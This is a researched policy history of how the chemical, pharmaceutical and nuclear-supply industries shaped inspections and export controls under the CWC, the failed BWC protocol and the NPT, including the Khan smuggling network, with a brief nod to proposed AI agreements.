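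Manufacturers elsewhere remained divided over inspections until a conference in Canberra in September 1989, which brought together diplomats and companies that made about 95 per cent of the world's chemicals. There the industry pledged to help governments achieve a global ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had spent months negotiating the statement. Developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared that a ban would hold back their economies. Iran and Iraq, which were accused of gassing each other's troops, joined the pledge, as did European industries linked to Libya's weapons programme. Their participation shows how little the pledge required of those who joined. Its main practical result was an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the treaty's negotiators.

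The forum's members shaped the procedures for inspecting commercial plants and worked to limit how much inspectors could see. But in June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked for more plants to be open to inspection. The draft focused on makers of listed dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The companies proposed making every plant in the world that could produce chemical weapons or their ingredients subject to random inspection. Each plant would then be inspected less often, foreign competitors would share the burden, and governments would find it harder to hide weapons production in unlisted factories.

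Governments were more cautious than the companies. The United States first favoured the industry's proposal, then worried about exposing military sites that handled the same chemicals. Some developing countries wanted to spare their young industries. The negotiators settled on a wider inspection regime than they had planned but a narrower one than the industry had requested.

The American association also tested the rules on its members. It held seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House fact sheet republished by the Federation of American Scientists. Companies also tried out the declaration forms. These tests made the association's later claim that the burden was manageable more credible than a forecast, but its own members had run the trials, and it was campaigning for the treaty when it reported the results.

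### The Senate debate of 1997

By April 1997 the convention was about to take effect with or without the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms, a determined opponent of the convention, heard business witnesses on 15 April. Frederick Webber, the association's president, brought a letter of support from his board, signed by executives of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, among others. According to the committee, he told the senators that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' worries and had put the inspection rules through repeated "live fire tests".

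Staying out of the convention would also have cost the companies business, because members must restrict their trade with states that have not joined. Members may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to these states, and three years after the convention took effect, they also had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. To export Schedule 3 chemicals to them, members need a certificate from the buyer's government that the chemicals will not be used in weapons, and the convention allowed for stricter controls after five years.

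Senator Joseph Biden reminded the hearing that the United States had insisted on such penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush. The penalties were meant to press hostile states to join, but if the Senate rejected the treaty, German and Japanese companies would have to apply them to American suppliers and customers. The association estimated that this put $500 million to $600 million a year in two-way trade at risk. The White House used the same figure in its appeal for ratification, in the sheet republished by FAS.

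That was a small sum for an industry that exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, but the expected cost of inspections was smaller still. Reinsch predicted about 40 routine inspections a year. If each cost $300,000, the highest estimate any company gave the committee, the total would be $12 million. A 5 per cent profit on $500 million of lost trade would be $25 million. These sums leave out paperwork, and the companies that lost trade would not always be the ones inspected, but they suggest that the industry as a whole was better off inside the treaty. The trade penalty cannot explain why the association first supported a ban, because it had supported one for well over a decade before the text was final.

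Opponents argued that the association represented big business. Helms noted that it had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 companies and perhaps 8,000. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, called the compliance costs a new tax on innovative firms. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee a week earlier that large companies could cope with the regulations and that the rules would help keep smaller competitors out of the market. Webber replied that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million.

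Some of the cost estimates proved doubtful. The oil company Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend as much as $500,000 a year on compliance at its three refineries, although the rules exempted refining. Sterling Chemicals put the cost of preparing for and completing one inspection at $200,000 to $300,000 or more. Sterling's objections surprised Webber, because a Sterling executive on his board had just signed the letter supporting the treaty.

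Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a small Texas manufacturer, accepted that the declaration would not be unduly burdensome, but he worried that an inspector watching one of his reactors could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. A maker of bulk chemicals might lose little, since anyone can buy a licence for those processes, but a speciality firm depends on methods it has developed itself and does not sell.

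Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supported this with trial inspections the US government had run at two chemical plants. At one, analysts could identify the product and some details of the process from soil and water collected outside the buildings. At the other, they could still detect a batch three weeks after production ended. Bailey added that a dishonest inspector could secretly wipe a surface with a handkerchief and have it analysed elsewhere.

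Reinsch answered that plants like Dixie's would face no inspections for at least three years. After that, his department would help each company draw up an agreement keeping inspectors away from sensitive areas. Such agreements addressed observation better than hidden sampling. However, the Office of Technology Assessment had already judged that inspections might increase the threat of industrial espionage only slightly, because spies had many other ways to steal secrets.

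The dispute over search powers was harder to settle. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, and a judge may issue a criminal warrant only on probable cause, meaning evidence that makes an offence likely. A government that demands a challenge inspection does not have to supply such evidence. Forbes and Bailey argued that the US government would therefore have to violate the Constitution or turn the inspectors away, and that other countries would copy a refusal. Reinsch promised that officials would get a warrant whenever a company withheld consent, but he did not explain what they would do if a judge refused to issue one.

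The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions attached. The United States joined the next day.

### The American implementing law

American plants stayed closed to inspectors for another three years. Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its detailed regulations at the end of 1999. Inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000. By the end of 1999, they had already made nine visits to Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites in Britain, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The United States had missed the convention's 30-day deadline for governments to file their initial declarations, which put the government, but not American companies, in breach.

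The act makes it an offence to obstruct an inspection or withhold records. If a company refuses entry, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine visit and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Companies can also seek damages from the US government if inspectors misuse their trade secrets, which was one of the industry's main requests.

Congress added two limits that go beyond protecting companies. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives governments no such right. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW normally uses a network of approved laboratories, 30 of them in 25 countries at the end of 2024, so that states need not trust one another's chemists. A laboratory in the United States would have to analyse any disputed sample from an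 American plant. Other governments can cite both provisions as precedents, much as Forbes and Bailey had predicted they would cite an American refusal.

### What the inspections have found

By the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 5,072 facilities large enough for inspection. The OPCW inspected 200 of them that year.

| Category | Facilities open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Average interval at that rate |
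|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| Other facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 25 years |

With 137 inspections a year across 4,441 "other" facilities, each facility would be inspected about once every 32 years on average. If plants were selected independently at random each year, a plant in this group would have a 73 per cent chance of going ten years without an inspection. Schedule 2 sites make up less than 5 per cent of the facilities, but took up about a third of the time inspectors spent on industry in 2024.

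The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that a visit leaves unresolved. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended that the declarations include fuller information. Errors in declarations led to three more visits, to plants that were not subject to inspection.

These results fit an industry that obeys the rules, but they would look much the same if a few plants were cheating. A plant that makes unlisted chemicals gets five days' notice of a visit that lasts at most one day. Bailey's evidence suggests that traces of a banned batch could survive a hurried clean-up, but inspectors need samples to find them, and they took samples in only six of the 200 inspections.

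Trade records provide another check, since the exporting and importing governments both report the larger shipments of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. The two governments' declarations for 2023 disagreed on 567 of 807 such shipments, or 70 per cent. The mismatches probably reflect poor record-keeping more than smuggling, but a diversion would be hard to spot among them.

No government requested a challenge inspection from the time the convention took effect through the end of 2024. As a result, the procedure has never been used on a company that resisted, and no American president has had to decide whether to use the power to refuse an inspection prompted by a formal accusation.

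The pattern barely changed in 2025, when inspectors again visited 200 facilities, in 39 countries. According to the director-general's statement to the OPCW council, 11 were Schedule 1 facilities, 49 were Schedule 2, 10 were Schedule 3 and 130 were others. In Britain, they inspected three commercial plants and left no issues unresolved. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, the same yearly total as from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic. The director-general warned that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing the 2026 plan.

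Governments have committed the most serious known violations. Syria joined in 2013 and amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a weapons factory and four research centres that it had left out. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had identified in its declarations were still unresolved. Routine inspections start from what a government declares, so they are poorly suited to finding a programme that the government is hiding.

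### The limits on production

The convention caps production only of chemicals that have almost no market. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. In Britain, 11 organisations had new licences to make or use them in 2025. Companies may produce any amount of other chemicals for peaceful purposes, provided they make the required declarations. In 2023, governments reported international shipments of about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

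The number of British sites declaring large-scale production of organic chemicals fell by half, from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025. But inspectors made only 93 visits to such sites in that time, too few to have driven plants out of business.

The chemical industry could support the convention because it had already given up weapons work and the rules left its profitable products alone. Inspectors check whether a plant is also doing something forbidden, and have no reason to care how fast its owner expands or what new legal products it develops. The convention is therefore good evidence that private companies will admit foreign inspectors and that managed access can make this tolerable. It is much weaker evidence that companies would accept limits on their main business, which some proposed AI agreements modelled on the OPCW would impose. An industry may also oppose inspections even when the banned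 activity is one it doesn't want to pursue, as American drug companies did when governments tried to add routine inspections to the ban on biological weapons.

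## The failed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons but does not provide for inspections. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a supplementary treaty, or protocol, that would have sent inspectors to relevant sites, including commercial ones. American drug companies opposed parts of the protocol and helped to weaken its inspection rules. The US government, which had its own reasons for opposing the rules, rejected the draft in July 2001.

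### A ban without inspectors

Many governments saw little military value in biological weapons when they negotiated the convention, according to *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000). The convention defines its ban by purpose, as the later chemical treaty does, and allows any type and quantity of microbe or toxin that has a peaceful justification. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) noted that the council had never ordered one.

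The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and still built the world's most formidable biological arsenal. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, made biological bombs and missile warheads before the 1991 Gulf War. Both governments hid the work behind apparently legitimate commercial activity, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report that the Washington think tank CSIS wrote with specialists from the drug and biotechnology industries.

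Biological weapons are also harder to find in a private plant than chemical ones. A useful stock of mustard gas or sarin weighs tonnes and requires a large factory. By Tucker's account, a few kilograms of dried anthrax would be enough for a weapon, and a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal in weeks. Companies use the same kind of equipment to make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt. A company that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin must first produce a large quantity of the toxin and inactivates it only late in the process, so finding the toxin in a plant does not show whether it is meant for a vaccine or a weapon.

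### What the protocol would have added

Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, issued a compromise text in March 2001. It combined annual declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, and would have created an international organisation to run them.

Governments would declare the sites most useful to a weapons maker, including the larger biodefence laboratories and plants that make licensed vaccines. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random. They could also make a "clarification visit" if consultations failed to settle a question about a declaration. Hosts would get at least two weeks' notice and decide what the inspectors saw, and the inspectors could take no samples (Rosenberg, *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, 2001).

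A government that suspected a violation could request an investigation, the protocol's version of a challenge inspection, at any site or in an area with a suspicious outbreak of disease. A facility investigation could go ahead only if half the executive council members present voted for it.

Supporters of random visits did not expect inspectors to catch a cheat in the act. Rosenberg relied on an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate plant, where it would have an excuse for its equipment and purchases. Random visits would make that cover risky. The government could move the programme to a secret site, but any equipment there that it should have declared would be evidence of a violation. The United States and Japan replied that cheats would probably use secret sites anyway, and that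 a competent one could fool inspectors even at a declared plant.

### The drug companies' objections

American drug companies had reason to distrust inspections before the talks began. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States formalised an arrangement for visits to one another's biological sites. British and American teams went to several places in Russia, but their hosts kept them out of suspicious areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under the same arrangement. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, which left the industry warier of foreign inspectors. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the arrangement, which had brought little benefit to the United States and none to Pfizer.

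The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association for American drug companies, endorsed the aims of a protocol in May 1996. According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett 1998), PhRMA's members feared losing trade secrets, suffering unwarranted damage to their reputations and having to follow expensive new rules. Gillian Woollett, the association's specialist on biological products, insisted that any monitoring respect due process and the presumption of innocence, and warned that an overambitious protocol could hold back new medicines.

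Drug companies had a reason specific to biology to fear for their trade secrets. A company may use a genetically engineered microbe to make its product, and anyone who obtains a few living cells can grow more. Tucker reported that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin had been valued at over $1 billion. The companies also worried about their reputations, because the public might remember an accusation of making germ weapons long after inspectors had dismissed it. Woollett told Tucker that a government should need a legitimate case before it could request even a clarification visit. PhRMA thought hostile states might otherwise use such visits to harass companies or spy on them.

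PhRMA also argued that visits to declared plants had little chance of detecting or deterring a violation. Drug makers routinely sterilise their fermenters between batches, so a violator with two weeks' notice could remove most traces of a banned organism. Purchases and imports are harder to hide. In Iraq, UN inspectors discovered that the government had imported 17 tons of culture medium, the nutrient in which bacteria grow, and could not account for it. Those inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, but their discovery shows that inspectors can find other evidence even when the fermenters are clean.

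PhRMA wanted inspections only after a formal accusation. Under its proposal, three quarters of the executive council would have to find probable cause before inspectors could enter, and the inspected company would have the final say over which information was confidential.

### What the scientists and the companies agreed on

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigns for arms control, considered it essential that inspectors visit sites even when no one had made an accusation. In August 2000 members of its working group published a joint paper with PhRMA representatives, including managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome. Klotz and colleagues recorded that the two sides still disagreed about these visits, as PhRMA did not think their value outweighed the risk to secrets and reputations. But both sides supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, and wanted managed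 access, the chemical treaty's method of shielding secrets, to apply whenever inspectors entered a site.

They also agreed on what an American implementing law should contain, including several provisions that would protect companies from their own government as much as from foreigners. The law would set out the rules of managed access and let a private plant's managers, not government officials, decide how to apply them. A company would help prepare any declaration about its site and could withhold approval. Companies could comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone taking part in a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement based on normal commercial standards.

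Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired the FAS group and co-wrote the paper, later argued in *Allergic Reaction* (2001) that the danger to secrets was manageable. She pointed out that American plants already admitted more intrusive inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their medicines. Other governments had reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and all 12 reports concluded that visits would help and that hosts could protect their secrets. American allies ran most of the trials, and many of them already favoured visits. The United States reported no trials, although a 1999 law required them. CSIS found that both the Clinton and Bush administrations had ignored that law.

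### The American rejection

The negotiators met again on 23 July 2001. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Pearson, 2001) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states urged the group to use Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

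*The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) reproduces part of Mahley's statement. He said that the traditional approach to arms control did not suit biological weapons, and that the protocol would neither improve verification nor do much to deter cheats. He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The State Department added that the protocol could weaken controls on exports of dual-use equipment. The talks ended on 17 August without agreement even on a procedural report.

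Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, disputed each of these claims. He calculated that the United States would receive at most seven visits a year. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had said that the protocol would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. Pearson pointed out that inspectors would work for the international organisation and that a government could exclude particular nationalities.

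### Did the industry kill the protocol?

The final text had moved a long way towards the drug companies.

| Issue | Chemical Weapons Convention | PhRMA's position | Tóth's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Required from many private plants | Acceptable | Required from vaccine plants but not most other drug plants |
| Visits without an accusation | Routine inspections | None | Random and clarification visits, with most drug plants exempt from random ones |
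| Vote on a challenge inspection | Three quarters can stop it | Three quarters must approve it | Half of those voting must approve it |

Rosenberg blamed American negotiators for most of the concessions. They had obtained the ban on sampling and the host's control over access, and in 2001 they opposed requiring declarations from any commercial producers except vaccine plants. The administration then complained that the text was too weak. A protocol can be both intrusive and ineffective, as PhRMA had argued all along, but the United States had itself demanded some of the gaps it was objecting to.

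A later academic study of the decision finds that the industry contributed to this outcome. The industry's concern for trade secrets, and especially its demands for managed access, weakened the proposed inspections, which added to officials' doubts about whether they would work. But the study assigns most of the responsibility to the government, arguing that any industry can be expected to resist regulation and that officials must decide whether the national interest requires them to overrule it.

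The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had also opposed random visits since the 1990s, partly to shield biodefence and other military programmes. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret projects to engineer a more dangerous anthrax strain, build a germ factory from commercially available parts and test a Soviet-designed germ bomb. Officials told the newspaper, as Pearson noted, that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

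Mahley's statements suggest that concern about commercial secrets was not decisive. In September 2000 he told Congress that inspections under the chemical treaty had shown how to protect confidential information, and that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable". The draft protocol then became easier on drug companies, yet in July 2001 he cited confidential business information as a reason to reject it. According to Dando and Whitby, he wrote in 2010 that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, and that officials had criticised other countries' proposals without developing alternatives. Rosenberg accused officials of encouraging the industry's complaints to hide their own motives. She was campaigning for the protocol, but the sequence of events fits her account.

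The United States was not the only obstacle. China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan had serious objections to the text, and several developing countries wanted to end Western controls on biological exports. These disputes might have defeated the protocol later, but none of those governments had rejected it outright.

### Why chemical and drug companies took different positions

The chemical industry asked for more plants to be open to inspection, while the drug industry wanted no routine visits. Part of the reason is that drug companies had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals. A drug company's value may depend on a few products and the organisms that make them. The contrast isn't complete, because small speciality chemical firms had similar fears and many drug plants already fell under the chemical treaty.

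Tóth's text also had nothing like the chemical treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, only guidelines on exports. Dando and Whitby quote Tucker's recommendation that the protocol copy the chemical treaty's rewards for members and penalties for non-members. Because the text had no such penalties, an American drug company could oppose the protocol without risking its exports.

Washington also treated the chemical and pharmaceutical industries differently. It invited chemical manufacturers to advise its negotiators in 1978, but PhRMA, the pharmaceutical trade association, had to ask the White House in September 1997 for an American position that would protect its members. The administration announced a position the following January without consulting the association. Tucker warned at the time that the resulting hostility could derail ratification.

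Many European companies belonged to the same multinational groups as American ones and had similar secrets, yet Rosenberg reported that European companies helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol. If she was right, the value of secrets cannot fully explain the American opposition, and how governments dealt with the companies probably mattered a good deal.

Some American specialists were also willing to help. The group that CSIS assembled in 2004 rejected the claim that nobody could verify compliance with the convention and designed a five-day trial inspection. They expected it to be less burdensome than a Food and Drug Administration inspection in most respects, though it might last longer and involve a larger team. They were experienced scientists and managers, but they did not speak for the whole industry, and their plan depended on companies volunteering their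 plants.

### Efforts to strengthen the convention since 2001

The talks required consensus, so the American refusal halted them even though several delegations wanted to continue (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). For two decades the United States declined to reopen the question of verification. It changed its position at a 2022 review conference, where members created a working group to consider measures to strengthen the convention, including legally binding ones.

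In December 2025 the group failed to adopt its final report, having agreed on about half of the draft. Sessions in February and August 2026 also produced only procedural reports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found some progress toward a body to review scientific developments, but governments remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, as they were in the 1990s talks.

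The group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five negotiating days to finish its report for the next review conference in 2027. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged it to tighten controls and warned that artificial intelligence could greatly increase the threat (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). Even a successful report would not bring inspectors into drug plants soon. The draft negotiators discussed in December 2025 proposed a further working group on compliance and verification (CBW Events, 2025). For now, members rely on a voluntary exchange of information, to which a record 117 had contributed by early December 2025.

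## Nuclear export controls and the companies that supplied weapons programmes

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, affects most industrial companies through their exports. Member governments must attach conditions to nuclear sales abroad, which they do by requiring companies to obtain licences. Companies still supplied a secret weapons programme in Iraq before 1991, and they supplied others until 2003 through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Governments tightened the rules after each scandal.

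Governments paid for the development of nuclear weapons. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, reports that the United States kept atomic technology secret until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, then released much of the information, and that commercial exports gradually began. But a weapons programme also needs pumps, valves, electronics and strong metals, which private firms had developed for other customers. Export controls therefore deal with a race between states in which companies are the suppliers.

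### Four layers of rules

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members to do without such weapons. Under Article III.2, no member may provide a country without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) points out that the article sets a condition for sales but does not require a government to refuse any that meet it.

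The treaty also does not specify which equipment counts. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier governments met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a list. According to their own account, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), they wanted to meet their obligations "on a basis of fair commercial competition". The list is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. It includes reactors and plants for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope used in bombs.

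India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group the next year. They included France, which had refused to join the NPT. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and added a second set, for dual-use goods, in 1992. Speaking for the group, Tropepi told the NPT's members that its guidelines also cover design information, which Article III.2 of the treaty leaves out (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). The group does not rule on licence applications and cannot limit what a member sells.

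| Layer | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article III.2 | Binds member states | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment |
| Zangger Committee list | None, though 39 governments have agreed to apply it | The same, item by item |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | None, though 48 governments have agreed to apply them | The same, plus technology and dual-use goods |
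| National export law | Binds companies | Whatever the state chooses to control |

A government that belongs to both groups may still barely restrict its exporters if its own law is weak or it has too few customs officers.

### An inverter for Pakistan

The inverter, a device that controls the frequency of an electric current, shows how these layers work. Lifts and many other machines use inverters, but a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, needs one that runs at an unusually high frequency. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy such inverters. They inferred from the order that Pakistan was probably building a centrifuge plant, but the existing nuclear controls did not cover the inverters because they had not been designed especially for nuclear use.

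In 1978 officials met the manufacturer, Emerson, and concluded that the only practical way to stop the export was to require a licence for inverters. An official at the Department of Trade reluctantly agreed that October, but doubted that the control would work and feared that it would harm other trade. The official wanted the government to refuse a licence only if the inverters were both suitable for gas centrifuges and likely to be used with them.

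Pakistan could still buy inverters from another country. Britain therefore planned to approach five governments whose companies made them, including those of the United States, West Germany and Switzerland, and then six more whose companies might be able to make them. It did not approach the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Moscow would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year Britain decided to control inverter exports.

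A company that receives a similar order today first compares the inverter with its country's control list, which in member states follows the group's dual-use list. If the inverter matches an entry, the company applies for a licence and usually attaches an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states what the goods are for. Licensing officials then consider whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that the buyer will divert the goods. They also check whether another member has already refused the sale and, if so, must consult that government before approving it. If the inverter falls just outside the list, the company generally needs no licence unless it knows, or the government tells it, that the goods may be used in a weapons programme.

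Companies often have little information about their buyers. The Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade* draws on two years of work with more than 300 British and foreign firms and trade bodies. It found that many firms can do little more than fill in the licence application and trust the government's judgement. A buyer may forge the end-user certificate or order through a front company, and can rename that company once a government blacklists it. Checking customers is also expensive. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82 per cent put such costs at 1 to 10 per cent of revenue, and another 12 per cent put them higher.

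### Commercial rivalry in the 1970s

Supplier states were competing for large contracts when they drew up the first guidelines. According to McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, France was proposing to sell reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. West Germany had agreed to supply sensitive technology to Brazil. A government that set strict conditions risked losing such contracts to one that did not.

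The United States, Britain and Canada wanted every supplier to demand full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, including those it built itself. France refused and would agree only to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win business by offering laxer terms. The 1978 guidelines therefore left out full-scope safeguards. The United States and Canada then imposed the condition on their own exporters, and Argentina and Brazil responded by giving lucrative contracts to suppliers that did not require it.

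France's motives were partly commercial, but it also regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want to tie its export policy to a treaty it had rejected. Britain supported the stricter condition, but one of its stated aims in 1975 was to avoid unnecessary burdens on its nuclear industry. A British official later warned that treating every dual-use export as sensitive "would seriously penalize British exports".

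After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. France opposed further meetings, saying that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. President Carter's administration had meanwhile turned its attention to reprocessing. It got France to cancel the plant for Pakistan, but Pakistan was already pursuing enrichment. Stewart argues that regular meetings would probably have produced common controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were buying. Instead, governments controlled some of these goods one by one, after asking each other for help, and coverage varied widely.

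### Iraq and the repairs of the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had bought large quantities of material and equipment from Western companies for a secret weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's history, a treaty member had bought dual-use items that the group's guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment on the trigger list. A company could therefore contribute to the programme without selling anything the guidelines restricted.

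Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum technology, was one of the main suppliers. Albright and Hinderstein report in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that it and its sister companies supplied secret nuclear programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan before reforming their practices in the early 1990s.

The revived group settled in only about a year questions it had left open since the 1970s. In Warsaw in April 1992, it adopted guidelines for dual-use goods and a system for notifying members of refused licences. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply. By then France was ready to accept this condition, and it joined the NPT that August. The Iraqi scandal gave governments a reason to hurry, but they already knew about the problem. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the dual-use working group, denied that the war had suddenly revealed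 it, and the British files on inverters support him.

Any list still leaves gaps, because a buyer can order something slightly below the specified performance. In 2004 the group therefore added a catch-all control to its guidelines. Members agreed to give themselves legal power over unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear weapons programme. Because this control depends on the buyer's purpose, it works only if the exporter or the government learns that purpose in time.

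Germany had moved earlier. In 1989 the public learned that a German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta, and revelations about Iraq followed. A 1990 law made it a crime for Germans to help develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even while working abroad. In the early 1990s Germany introduced a catch-all control of its own and set up a separate export-licensing office. It also required exporters of sensitive goods to make a member of their top management personally responsible for compliance.

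Stricter rules for companies did not necessarily reach their former employees. In November 2004 Switzerland arrested Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for Leybold Heraeus in the 1970s and early 1980s. Malaysian police alleged in a report that he had tried to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya from South Africa.

### The Khan network

Khan obtained centrifuge designs from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, in the mid-1970s. He returned to Pakistan to run its enrichment programme and bought parts from Urenco's European suppliers. From 1987 his network also sold centrifuge technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya.

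Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges. Each needed roughly 100 different components, so the network had to produce about a million parts. The finished plant could have made enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. No single company could have taken on such an order without attracting attention. Albright and Hinderstein describe how the network divided the order among workshops in several countries. The workshops sent finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there for Libya.

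The suppliers differed in how much they knew. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) made aluminium parts in Malaysia and supplied 15 per cent of the components destined for Libya. A Malaysian police investigation indicated that its owners were unaware of the network's activities. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan living in Dubai, coordinated the manufacturing, and a Swiss citizen, Urs Tinner, allegedly supervised production at the factory. Malaysia had weak export controls and did not belong to the suppliers' group. In October 2003 Western governments seized SCOPE's parts aboard the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya.

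In South Africa, Tradefin Engineering made equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and removing it. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. South Africa was a member of the suppliers' group, so membership alone did not stop the company from making it.

Urs Tinner's father, Friedrich, an engineer, had supplied Khan with centrifuge components for decades, along with Urs and another son, Marco. According to *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers* (Wagner, 2025), the CIA recruited the family in 2003, and they handed over blueprints and parts. This complicated their prosecution, because Swiss law forbids citizens to work with foreign intelligence services. In 2007 the Swiss government used emergency powers to destroy nearly 900,000 files from the case, including evidence of the CIA's involvement.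 Swiss courts eventually sentenced the Tinners to between 24 and 50 months. They had already served much of that time while awaiting trial and went free almost immediately.

Another Swiss supplier, VAT, asked its government before exporting components needed for enrichment. The government approved the sale because its export ban covered only complete centrifuges. Wagner considers the purpose of the equipment obvious and blames commercial greed as well as weak law. But a prosecutor would have struggled to punish VAT for an export that the government had authorised. In the Tinner case, by contrast, the state had grounds to punish the family but destroyed much of the evidence.

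Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology and received a conditional pardon. A year later Pakistan had detained many of his associates but prosecuted none.

### Resolution 1540

Malaysia's part in the network exposed the weakness of supplier clubs. As more countries learned to make precise components, more of the possible suppliers were outside the clubs. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to "take and enforce effective measures" to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. Its main aim is to keep these from terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors.

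The Council can bind all UN members without ratification, but governments still had to pass and enforce the laws. The resolution contains no control list, and each state largely decides for itself which measures are effective. The suppliers' group offers its own lists as a model.

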